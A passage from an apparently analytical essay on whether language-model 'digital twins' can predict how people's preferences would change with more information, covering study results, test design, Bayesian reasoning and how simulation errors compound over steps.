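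| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with a language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The additional answers made the twins slightly better at ranking people but not significantly more accurate than demographics alone. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and performance stayed modest.

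Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) obtained better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They combined surveys with two-hour interviews of 1,052 American adults about their lives and views, and the latest version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations chose the person's actual answer 72.8 percent of the time. Predictions from demographics alone were right 60.4 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time two weeks later, so the simulations closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

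The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money. This may help explain why Peng and colleagues found so little benefit from rich profiles. A long conversation about someone's life and politics gives good clues to their general attitudes, but many of the 19 new studies put people in unfamiliar situations.

Predicting a person's general attitudes, which are stable, is different from predicting their response to a treatment. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both the participants and their simulations. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, though five effects are too few for much confidence in that figure. The simulated effects were also too large, by a median factor of 4.9 when the simulations used interviews and surveys and 8.2 when they used only demographics. These comparisons, too, were between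 group averages, so they didn't test whether a simulation could identify which participants would respond.

Information experiments are a particular problem for twins because the underlying model often already contains the fact that the experiment supplies. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where their human counterparts did not. If a voter thinks foreign aid takes 25 percent of the budget, her twin's answer without the true figure has to reflect that belief. If it reflects the true share of 1 percent instead, it will be nearly the same as the answer with the figure, and the predicted shift in her opinion will be close to zero. Including the voter's own estimate in the profile should help, but this is possible only for beliefs she has been asked about.

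A twin could also fill in the answer that an experiment leaves unknown. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, describe this method. For a person in the informed group, it subtracts the twin's prediction without the fact, $m_i(0)$, from the person's real answer:

$$\hat{d}_i = Y_i(1) - m_i(0)$$

If the woman rates the health program at 60 after reading the fact and her twin gives 50 without it, her estimated shift is 10 points. Any error in the twin's answer causes an equally large error in this estimate. In the climate simulations by Li and Ji, models missed individual answers by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, and an error that size would be much larger than the 10-point shift. Subtracting the twin's prediction without the fact from its prediction with the fact cancels errors common to both, but that estimate doesn't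 use the woman's own response.

Even the average of these estimates is biased unless the twins' predictions are right on average, and Arbour and colleagues say language models' predictions rarely are. They recommend using the predictions only to make a human experiment's estimate of the average effect more precise.

A better test could recruit the people whom existing twins model. Researchers could ask all of them about a policy, give a randomly chosen half a relevant fact, and ask everyone again. If the twins' predicted shifts matched the measured changes no better in the informed half than in the control half, the twins would be predicting only noise and the usual movement toward the middle. A clearly better match in the informed half would be evidence that the twins can predict individual shifts.

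## Whether success on tested shifts supports untested extrapolation

Even a model that predicted individual shifts well would have done so only for the few facts that researchers gave people. To use it as a guide to informed preferences, someone needs an argument like this:

1. The model accurately predicts how preferences change when people learn a few facts.
2. Learning everything relevant changes preferences by the same process.
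3. Therefore, the model's predictions of informed preferences deserve trust.

Experiments can establish that a model accurately predicts how preferences shift when people learn a few facts, at least for group averages. They provide much less evidence that further learning works by the same process. Even if people respond to the hundredth fact as they do to the first, the model may have predicted the early shifts by a shortcut that stops working later.

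Society in Silico's *Simulating Values* is an example of this reasoning. GPT-4o forecast the results of a 2024 survey with an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for a straight-line trend. The author then projected American attitudes to 2100, although every model had missed a 17-point fall in acceptance of same-sex relations.

### Whether further learning works the same way

People's response to a little information can be a poor guide to their response to a lot. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010), in *The Affective Tipping Point*, ran a mock presidential primary with four fictional candidates from each participant's own party. Participants had 25 minutes to look up the candidates' positions and backgrounds. After about seven minutes, they said which candidate they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups in which new information about their preferred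 candidate had a 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent chance of clashing with their own views. For a fifth group, the researchers left the candidate's positions unaltered.

By the end, the candidate's ratings had clearly fallen only in the 40 and 80 percent groups. A model fitted to the smaller doses would have predicted that unwelcome information makes no difference. With only 189 usable participants, or about 38 per group, the experiment can't show exactly where the change begins and could have missed small declines at the lower doses.

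Redlawsk and colleagues think that people explain away a little bad news about a candidate they like, until enough of it makes them anxious and more careful. Under a full-information theory, explaining away bad news would count as bad reasoning. If Redlawsk and colleagues are right, an experiment that gives people one or two unwelcome facts partly measures a failing that an idealized person wouldn't have.

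*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found the opposite pattern in people who made several online searches about a debated topic. Most of the change in their attitudes came with the first search. A model that gave each later search as large an effect as the first would predict too much change.

Adding information can also change how people see its source. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that giving more arguments makes a speaker seem both more expert and more intent on persuading. Wharton@Work's *For Effective Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014) describes a study by Carlson and Shu in which three reasons attracted interest, but adding more made people skeptical. Catapano points out in *15 reasons you should read this article!* that earlier research had generally found that many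 good arguments persuade better than a few.

Even a message on an unrelated subject can change how people respond to an argument. In *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), participants read a message in favor of a Pacific trade agreement. When the same speaker also opposed abortion, support for the agreement among people who favored abortion rights was 11 points lower than after the trade message alone. When the two messages came from different speakers, the difference disappeared. Tests on single messages don't show how well a model predicts the effects of such combinations, or of facts that matter only together.

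Learning may also change how people respond to later information. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe a theory in which well-informed people are more likely to think of counterarguments when they read something that challenges their views. If the theory is right, a woman who has learned fifty facts about a health program may respond to the next one quite differently than she would today.

Those differences all concern the amount of information. An informed preference, as Brandt and Railton define it, also requires vivid imagination and better reasoning, which participants don't gain just by being given facts. Even when the information is the same, a model may predict one kind of human response less accurately than another. Li and Ji tested the same messages on attitudes and on actions, and the models' errors were largest for actions.

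Accuracy also varies by topic. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication study by Cui and colleagues in which the models' success rate in reproducing main effects dropped from 77 to 42 percent on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* found that the setting matters too, with evidence changing partisans' minds less when the context was hostile. A person's informed view of a health program may depend on her views about taxes, fairness and race, so predicting it may require accuracy on several topics, including those on which models are least accurate.

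Finally, most of the successful tests compare groups, but an informed preference belongs to one person. Pohl and colleagues note that researchers who simulate social media debates usually check only the overall outcome, not whether each step matches what a person would do.

### Models that follow surface features

A model can fit every observed choice and still have learned the wrong pattern. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models generalize from the value behind a person's choices or from a superficial feature that happens to accompany it.

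Their prompts described a series of choices between AI assistants. In one case, the user always chooses an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. The examples don't show whether the user cares about avoiding harm or about formal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but speaks informally or one that is fair and speaks formally.

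On average, nine models chose the option that matched the value only 30 percent of the time, with individual models scoring between 23 and 40 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the models leaned toward the surface feature. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and the larger models did slightly worse overall than the smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33 percent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

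This test is deliberately harsh because the value and the surface feature fit the examples equally well, so a model that follows the surface feature is also consistent with them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. People did well when the researchers told them which value the user held, but this doesn't show how often they would have worked it out from the choices alone. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

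The benchmark is about choices, so it is only indirect evidence about how models predict responses to facts, but the same confusion is possible in those predictions. If the important facts in past experiments were mostly written in vivid language, a model could predict the shifts from the vividness alone. It would then mispredict the effect of an important fact stated dryly.

### Reasons to extrapolate anyway

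Still, some extrapolation has succeeded. GPT-4 predicted average effects about as well in studies that were unpublished when its training data ended as in studies published before then. Such checks are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human forecasts of the same results.

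We can also reasonably expect people to stay somewhat consistent as they learn more. The woman judging the health program uses the same memory and many of the same values to weigh the tenth fact as the first. If she cares about sick children when she reads one sentence about them, she will probably still care after reading twenty. The process only has to stay similar enough that what a model has learned about her early responses helps to predict the later ones.

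Refusing to extrapolate also involves a prediction. Someone who follows the woman's present preference because no one can check a prediction of her informed one is in effect predicting that all the facts she doesn't know would, on balance, leave her preference unchanged. That is probably a bad prediction for a voter who thinks foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget, and even a poor estimate from the model may be better.

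These are good reasons to take a model's predictions somewhat seriously, especially for small additions to what researchers have tested. The lack of a better test can justify preferring the model's estimate to the alternatives, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### How much a pass or a failure should count

A simple calculation shows how much a successful test should change someone's mind. Let $E$ be the claim that a model extrapolates well, meaning that its predictions of much larger idealizations are close to the truth. Before the test, an observer gives $E$ a probability of 0.3. She thinks that a model that extrapolates well would pass a test on single facts 95 percent of the time. A model that doesn't would still pass 60 percent of the time, because being good at single facts takes much less. If the model passes, the probability becomes:

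$$P(E \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.285}{0.705} \approx 0.40$$

If it fails, the probability becomes:

$$P(E \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.05}{0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.015}{0.295} \approx 0.05$$

A pass adds about 10 percentage points to the probability that the model extrapolates well, and a failure subtracts about 25. A failure has the larger effect because a model that extrapolates badly is eight times as likely to fail as one that extrapolates well, while a model that extrapolates well is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't.

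Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. Five passes would raise the probability to 0.81 if they were independent. But a model that passes one test on single facts will usually pass the next, whether or not it extrapolates. If both kinds of model have a 95 percent chance of passing again after passing once, the second pass leaves the probability at 0.40. Hundreds of successful predictions of one type can therefore be weak evidence about a different type.

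A failure is weaker evidence against a model if a good model could easily fail by chance. If noisy human data made a model that extrapolates well fail 20 percent of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the model extrapolates well only to 0.18. The measured shift must also be a valid standard for judging predictions of informed preferences. A model that ignores framing would fail a test of framing effects, but it might be the better guide to an informed preference.

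A pass is more informative when a model that cannot extrapolate would probably fail the test. Suppose the probability that a model can extrapolate is 0.3 before testing. If a model that cannot extrapolate passes only 10 percent of the time and one that can passes 80 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability to 0.77 and a failure lowers it to 0.09.

Several features would make a test harder in the right way:

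- The model has to predict the effect of more facts than anyone used to fit it.
- Some of the facts matter only together, so adding up their separate effects gives the wrong answer.
- Some of the facts change nothing. In the replication study by Cui and colleagues, models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that weren't significant in people.
- Some important facts appear in dry language and some trivial ones in vivid language, as in the benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, where the value and the surface feature come apart.

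The probabilities in this example are judgments rather than frequencies, because nobody can count how often models that passed a test were later right about informed preferences. But researchers can count how often models that predict the effects of one fact also predict the effects of eight. If most fail with eight, the observer should lower her estimate for larger idealizations too.

### Two strategies for validating simulated participants

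Hullman and colleagues compare two strategies for learning about people from simulated participants. In the heuristic strategy, researchers show that a model matches human results in one setting, then use the model alone in a related one. Some proponents would extend this to questions that no human participant can answer today, such as what attitudes people will hold in the future. Using a model's record on single facts to support its predictions of informed preferences applies the same strategy.

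Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the model's training data includes neither the test scenarios nor the ones to which researchers want to generalize. Developers of the largest commercial models usually don't publish their training data, so researchers often can't check this directly.

The model's errors must also not distort the comparison the researchers want to make. If they are comparing parties, for example, the errors must not vary systematically with party. High accuracy doesn't ensure this. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model assigned about 90 percent of yes-or-no labels correctly. Estimates based on those labels were still off by roughly 30 percent, and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Researchers with enough human answers to be sure the errors were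 harmless would hardly need the simulation.

The other strategy is statistical calibration, which uses some real people's answers to correct the model's predictions, as in the combined estimate that van Loon and Kanopka describe. The method works even if the model is biased, but it assumes that the real participants come from the same population as the simulated ones, or that researchers can reweight them to match it, and that the model was not trained on the study's data.

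So far, calibration has added only a little precision. In a study by Broska and colleagues, combining 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas with 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. A second team found gains of up to 14 percent in two large surveys.

Researchers can't calibrate a model for full information, because that would require answers from some fully informed people. They can calibrate it only up to the largest amount of information they have given to real participants, and beyond that they have to rely on the heuristic strategy. If the model's errors grow with the number of facts, a correction estimated from small sets of facts will be wrong for large ones.

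### A test with one, two, four and eight facts

Researchers can at least measure how a model's errors change as people learn more. For the public health program, they could list 16 true facts, half of which they expect to raise support and half to lower it. Each participant would rate the program from 0 to 100, then read zero, one, two, four or eight of the facts, with the number and order chosen at random. Afterward, participants would answer comprehension questions and rate the program again.

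Everyone should read the same number of sentences. Someone assigned two facts about the program would also read six true but irrelevant ones, so that the effect of a tedious survey isn't mistaken for the effect of learning more. All the facts should come from one neutral source, since speakers and their apparent motives can change how people respond.

An earlier German experiment by Shamon and colleagues shows that a survey can give participants this much to read. According to *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022), 1,078 participants each received seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways to generate electricity, such as coal or wind power. The researchers randomized the order of the arguments (*Biased processing and opinion polarization*, 2022). But every participant received all 14, so the results can't show how the response depends on the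 number of arguments.

The graded test could use all 16 single facts, plus 16 random sets of two facts, 16 of four and 16 of eight. With 300 people for each of these 64 sets and a control group of 3,000, it would need 22,200 participants. That is a large sample, but less than a third the size of the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion.

The researchers would fit the model using only the results for one and two facts, whether by choosing a prompt, estimating a scale factor or fine-tuning. Then they would freeze the model and publicly register its predictions for the sets of four and eight facts before collecting any answers to those sets. This prevents them from adjusting the prompt until the predictions match the results and ensures the model hasn't seen the results.

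For each set of facts $S$, let $\hat\Delta_S$ be the predicted average shift and $\bar\Delta_S$ the measured one. The typical error for sets of $k$ facts, $\text{Error}_k$, comes from:

$$\text{Error}_k^2 = \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{S}\left[(\hat\Delta_S - \bar\Delta_S)^2 - v_S\right]$$

Here $M_k$ is the number of sets of that size and $v_S$ is the part of the squared error that comes from sampling. If the changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points among those who read facts and 14 in the control group, as in the earlier example, each measured shift is typically off by about 1.1 points. Without the subtraction, even a perfect model would appear to make errors of that size.

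The researchers should compare the model with two simple rules, the no-change baseline and simple addition. Simple addition predicts the sum of the measured effects of the single facts:

$$\hat\Delta_S^{\text{add}} = \sum_{f \in S}\bar\Delta_f$$

Adding eight estimates also combines their sampling errors. With 300 people per fact, their sum would typically be off by more than 3 points even if the true effects added up exactly. A fair comparison has to subtract this expected error or put more people in the control group and the groups that read a single fact.

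The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each is a typical error in points):

| Number of facts | No change | Simple addition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Nobody could tell which model to trust from the results with one or two facts. With eight facts, Model A's error is a third of the no-change baseline's, while Model B does worse than both that baseline and simple addition. Simple addition predicts well for pairs but badly for larger sets, so Model A must be doing something better than adding up separate effects.

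The effect of the order of the facts should be tested separately. If people who read the favorable facts first end up 6 points higher than people who read them last, no single number is the right prediction for that set of facts, and a good model should predict the 6-point difference. A model that predicts the same result for both orders leaves out part of how people learn, even if its average is correct.

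A computer draws the sets at random from a fixed list of 12,870 possible sets of eight facts, so a model's error on the sets that people read is an estimate of its error on the whole list. Hullman and colleagues describe an earlier use of this idea by Manning and Horton. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorized some of the material, but it doesn't apply to anything outside the list.

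Plotting the errors against the number of facts suggests a way to go further, which is to extend the curve. This is risky. Two formulas fit Model A's errors to within about 0.1 points for every number of facts tested:

$$1.5 + 0.5\log_2 k \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5\,k^{1/3}$$

For 1,000 facts, the first gives an error of about 6.5 points and the second an error of 15. An experiment of this size couldn't distinguish between them. No one would know how far people's preferences would have moved after that many facts either, so it would be unclear whether a prediction with even the smaller error is more accurate than predicting no change.

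### What several days of deliberation would add

Reading eight facts takes a few minutes. In a longer version, participants could return over several days to learn more, question experts, discuss the program with other people and think about it in between. Deliberative polls already do much of this over a weekend, but their participants usually all follow the same schedule. Randomly assigning people to one, three or six days would show how a model's accuracy changes as deliberation continues.

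A longer experiment could also let participants choose some of what they learn. A nurse and an accountant will have different questions about the health program, and the facts that would change the nurse's mind may not be on a list the researchers wrote in advance. The model would have to predict both what each person asks and how she responds to the answer. At the end, the researchers could explain the procedure and ask whether participants stand by their new opinions.

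People who come back for six days are probably more interested in politics than people who drop out. The researchers would therefore need to ask everyone, including dropouts, for a final rating, and perhaps pay them well for it.

Participants might be able to learn a hundred facts in a week, and the week could include a day on a dialysis ward. But nobody yet knows some of the facts that matter, such as how the program's patients will be doing in thirty years. Researchers can't give participants those facts, so they can't test whether a model predicts the response to them. Each participant can also go through the week only once, so researchers can't later measure what she would have thought if she had learned the same things in a different order.

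## How errors grow over many simulated steps

In simulated idealization, every step after the first starts from the model's previous prediction. If the model's prediction after one fact about the public health program is 2 points too high, it predicts the woman's response to the next fact as if she liked the program slightly more than she would. The effect of this error on the final prediction depends on how strongly her earlier opinions influence her later ones.

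### The error after each step

Let $P_t$ be the woman's real opinion after step $t$ and $\hat P_t$ the simulated one, so that the error is $e_t = \hat P_t - P_t$. For any starting opinion, let $F$ give the opinion a real person would hold after the next step, and let $\hat F$ give the model's prediction. The error after the next step then has two parts:

$$e_{t+1} = \underbrace{\hat F(\hat P_t) - F(\hat P_t)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{F(\hat P_t) - F(P_t)}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}$$

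The new error is the model's mistake about someone who really does hold the simulated opinion. The old error carried forward is the gap that would remain between two real people if one started from the simulated opinion, the other started from the true one, and both learned the same thing. If the new error is always $b$ and each step multiplies a gap by $L$, this becomes:

$$e_{t+1} = L\,e_t + b$$

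A step leaves a difference in opinion unchanged when $L$ is 1, shrinks it by a fifth when $L$ is 0.8, and increases it by a fifth when $L$ is 1.2. The difference may grow because someone who likes the program a little more reads the next report about it more charitably.

If the simulation starts from the woman's real opinion, the error after $n$ steps is:

$$e_n = b\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

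The table shows this error in points for $b = 2$.

| Steps | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 52 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | More than 100 |

A model that misses by 2 points on a single fact could therefore be off by 9 or 52 points after ten facts. The prediction becomes useless long before the error reaches the end of the 100-point scale, where the equation stops applying.

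*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a more general version for computers that plan ahead with a learned model of their surroundings. If the model's error in one step is never more than $\Delta$, its error after $n$ steps is at most the sum above with $\Delta$ in place of $b$. The one-step limit must hold from every starting point, including those that only the simulation reaches, but an experiment measures the model's error only for opinions that real participants hold.

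### Errors in one direction and errors that cancel

A constant $b$ describes a model that errs in the same direction at every step, for example by always overestimating how much good news raises support. If each new error is instead independent of the others, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the errors partly cancel. The variances add up, so the standard deviation after ten steps at $L = 1$ is:

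$$2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

That compares with 20 points for the constant error. The corresponding figures are 3.3 points at $L = 0.8$ and 18.4 at $L = 1.2$.

Real simulations probably make both kinds of error. A constant bias of half a point per step is hard to notice next to random errors of 2 points. But at $L = 1$, each adds up to 8 points after 16 steps, and the accumulated bias is larger from then on.

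Running the simulation many times reveals only the random part of the error. Even if 200 runs all end between 68 and 72, the woman herself might end at 50, because all the runs could share the same bias.

### How much of an early difference survives in people

For beliefs about numbers, existing experiments give a rough estimate of $L$. With a learning rate of $r$, a person's new belief is:

$$(1 - r) \times \text{old belief} + r \times \text{figure}$$

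So $L$ is $1 - r$. The learning rate of 0.32 in the recession study gives an $L$ of 0.68, and a 10-point difference between two people's estimates would shrink to 6.8 points after both read the same forecast. Two weeks later, the learning rate had fallen to 0.13, so the difference would have grown back to 8.7 points.

Preferences are harder to study. Researchers can't simply compare people who start with different opinions of the health program, because those people also have different values. Random noise in survey answers also makes $L$ look smaller than it is, because someone whose first answer was too high by chance will probably give a lower one next time.

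A better experiment would create the initial difference in ratings by random assignment, without giving anyone information. Researchers could show half of the participants a photograph of a smiling patient that raises their ratings by 10 points, then give everyone the same series of facts. If 8 points of the difference remained after one fact, $L$ would be about 0.8. But 8 points would be hard to distinguish from 10 after a single step, because with 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is 2.2 points. After five steps, the difference would be about 3 points at $L = 0.8$, 10 at $L = 1$ and 25 at $L = 1.2$. Because the photograph's effect would fade even without the facts, the researchers would also need two control groups, one that saw the photograph and one that didn't, who then read something irrelevant for the same length of time.

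$L$ probably varies from step to step. In the mock primary by Redlawsk and colleagues, people seemed to explain away small amounts of bad news about a candidate they liked. If people who like a candidate more also explain away more, small differences in liking would grow at first, then shrink once there was too much bad news to explain away. Every later value of $L$ multiplies an early error, so one experience that doubles the differences between people, such as a change of career, also doubles all the errors the simulation has made so far. Path dependence in idealization itself also means that some early differences never disappear.

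### When convergence makes errors shrink

If $L$ is below 1, old errors fade. At $L = 0.8$, a 20-point mistake about the woman's starting opinion contributes only about 2 points after ten steps. The model still makes new errors, so the total approaches a fixed level:

$$\frac{b}{1 - L} = \frac{2}{0.2} = 10 \text{ points}$$

Errors larger than 10 points shrink toward 10, and smaller ones grow toward it. This is the most favorable case for simulated idealization, because even a thousand-step simulation would be off by only 10 points if the new error at each step stayed at 2 points. This case requires real people with different starting opinions to move closer together as they learn the same things.

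Convergence in a simulation doesn't by itself show that the simulation is accurate. Suppose that real people who start at 70 stay at 70, but a model moves every opinion a fifth of the way toward 50 at each step. The first prediction is 66, an error of 4 points. After ten steps, the simulated opinion is about 52, an error of about 18 points. Simulations that start from 20, 50 or 80 also end close to 50, and a researcher could easily mistake this convergence for an informed preference that everyone shares.

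Language models do tend to behave like this. Pohl and colleagues found that most of their models placed too many people at the neutral point after a single update. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama models debated one another without instructions to agree, and their final positions were closer together after seven rounds than after three. Human debaters might not move any closer together after the third round.

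A language model's opinions can also move toward a point unrelated to where the discussion began. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard equation for group discussion, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own first opinion and other people's current ones, so no opinion can leave the range in which the group started. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models fit this description. In other families, opinions moved toward a hidden anchor that differed from the model's starting opinion, and they could end up outside the original range.

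A model may change some of its answers simply because it is asked to reconsider them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes an experiment in which five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, a copy that was asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers changed its own 37 percent of the time. If that rate held at every step, only about 1 percent of answers would stay the same through ten steps, though the answers might well stop changing sooner.

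These were difficult factual questions, so the rate for opinions may be quite different. But a researcher can easily check for the problem by running the simulation for ten steps without any new information and seeing how far the opinions move. Each step can also have a control run in which the model gets an irrelevant fact. The effect of the relevant fact is then the difference between the two runs.

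### A small mistake about scale

GPT-4's predictions in the large archive of survey experiments were most accurate when multiplied by 0.56. Suppose a model predicts that each of ten facts will raise the woman's support by 5 points, for a total of 50. Multiplying by 0.56 gives 28 points. If the right factor for these facts is 0.45, the true total is 22.5, so the scaled prediction is 5.5 points too high. The error for each fact is about half a point, which few experiments could detect.

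For predicted shifts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a scale factor $s$ and a correct factor $s^*$, the accumulated error is:

$$(s - s^*)\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t$$

If six of the facts each raised support by 5 points and four each lowered it by 5, the predicted shifts would sum to only 10 points and the error would be 1.1 points. Mistakes about scale therefore cause the largest errors when nearly all the facts shift support in the same direction, as they might for someone with a badly mistaken view of the program. These are also the people whose informed preferences would differ most from their present ones.

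A factor of 0.45 isn't especially pessimistic. The interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues overestimated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9. Correcting for an overestimate of that size means multiplying by about 0.2, which would reduce the total to 10 points.

The right factor may also change from one fact to the next. If it starts at 0.56 but people respond a tenth less to each fact than to the one before, the true total is about 18 points instead of 28. An experiment on single facts can't reveal this, because it measures only how people respond to the first fact they see.

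It also matters when the researcher applies the factor. If the researcher applies it only at the end, the simulated woman will have moved from 50 to 95 before she sees the last fact. The model then predicts how an enthusiast would respond to that fact, while the real woman would be at 70 or 75. Scaling each shift before simulating the next step avoids this.

### How precise a test would have to be

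Researchers can subtract a bias they know about, so what accumulates is their uncertainty about its size. Suppose they want the accumulated bias after ten steps to be within 5 points. At $L = 1$, they have to know the bias per step to within 0.5 points. To measure a difference between two groups with a 95 percent margin of error of $\delta$, when answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs:

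$$n = 2\sigma^2\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 25$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this comes to about 19,200 people per group. A researcher who wants to be within 5 points after only one step needs about 190.

| $L$ | Accumulated bias after ten steps, as a multiple of $b$ | Margin of error needed per step | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 points | 3,800 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 points | 19,200 |
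| 1.2 | 26 | 0.19 points | 129,000 |

At $L = 1$, the number of people needed per group grows with the square of the number of steps, from 19,200 for ten steps to about 77,000 for 20 and 1.9 million for 100. If participants also gave their opinion beforehand, and those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, ten steps would require about 6,900 people per group.

Researchers can also pool many experiments. Forty experiments with 480 people per group give the same precision as one with 19,200 per group, but only if the model has the same bias in all of them, which is unlikely. If the bias varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 3 points, estimating its average to within 0.5 points takes about 180 experiments of that size. Larger experiments help only a little, because even with unlimited participants it would take about 140.

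Correcting for the average bias also doesn't remove the error in a particular simulation. Suppose researchers have measured the average perfectly and subtracted it. Each of the ten steps still has its own bias, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If these biases are independent, they add up to a typical error of about 9.5 points. But if the bias comes from the topic, so that the model is 3 points too favorable about every fact concerning this health program, the total error is 30 points.

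Pooling therefore assumes that the steps of the simulation resemble a random selection of the experiments in the pool. The climate experiments that Li and Ji studied give a reason to doubt this, since about half of the variation in the models' errors was between countries. The simulated woman at step ten also knows much more than the participants in the pooled experiments, who knew roughly what ordinary people know.

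### Learners that meet their own mistakes

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem in imitation learning, where a computer learns a task from recordings of an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. One test case was a racing game. An expert driver stays on the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back onto it. A learner that leaves the road by mistake therefore has little training in how to recover, and is likely to make another mistake.

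Suppose the learner makes a mistake in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. The chance that it has made its first mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. If, in the worst case, it gets everything wrong from then on, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is at most:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which this kind of growth actually occurs. The learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. By their formula, a learner that is wrong 1 percent of the time when given the correct previous item makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it has to use its own previous prediction instead.

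The square appears because this result adds up the errors at every step of the path. In the recursion with $L = 1$ and $b = 2$, the error after ten steps is 20 points, but the errors at all ten steps sum to 110. For predicting only the woman's final opinion, the 20-point error is the one that matters.

But the racing example also shows why $b$ may not stay constant. The further a simulated opinion is from anything in the model's training data, the worse the next prediction is likely to be. Suppose the new error is 2 points plus a fifth of the error so far. Even if $L$ is 1 for real people, the recursion becomes:

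$$e_{t+1} = e_t + (2 + 0.2\,e_t) = 1.2\,e_t + 2$$

The error after ten steps is then 52 points instead of 20. To predict how a simulation's errors will grow, researchers therefore need to know both $L$, measured in people, and how quickly the model gets worse as it moves away from real opinions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's recordings and then attempts the task itself. The expert marks what they would have done in each situation the learner got into. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats, so that it learns how to get back onto the road.

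With this feedback, the expected total loss from the learner's mistakes is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the total grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a mistake is irreversible, and then the method brings no improvement.

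Later research shows that errors don't have to grow rapidly even without such feedback. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes learners that train by maximizing the probability they assign to the expert's recorded actions, which is also how language models normally learn from text. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one rule for all steps, the total error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. This result assumes recordings of the expert performing the whole task and a learner capable of matching the expert exactly. For experts who act partly at random, as people do when they answer surveys, growth with the square of the number of steps can be unavoidable.

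*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a less favorable result for tasks in which actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles. Errors in these tasks can grow exponentially even in systems that seem well behaved, as they do in the recursion when $L$ is above 1. The paper also reports that learners can avoid this growth if the expert's examples are sufficiently spread out. For experiments on preferences, this suggests recruiting people with a wide range of starting opinions and knowledge, including combinations that are rare in the population.

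### Where the feedback runs out

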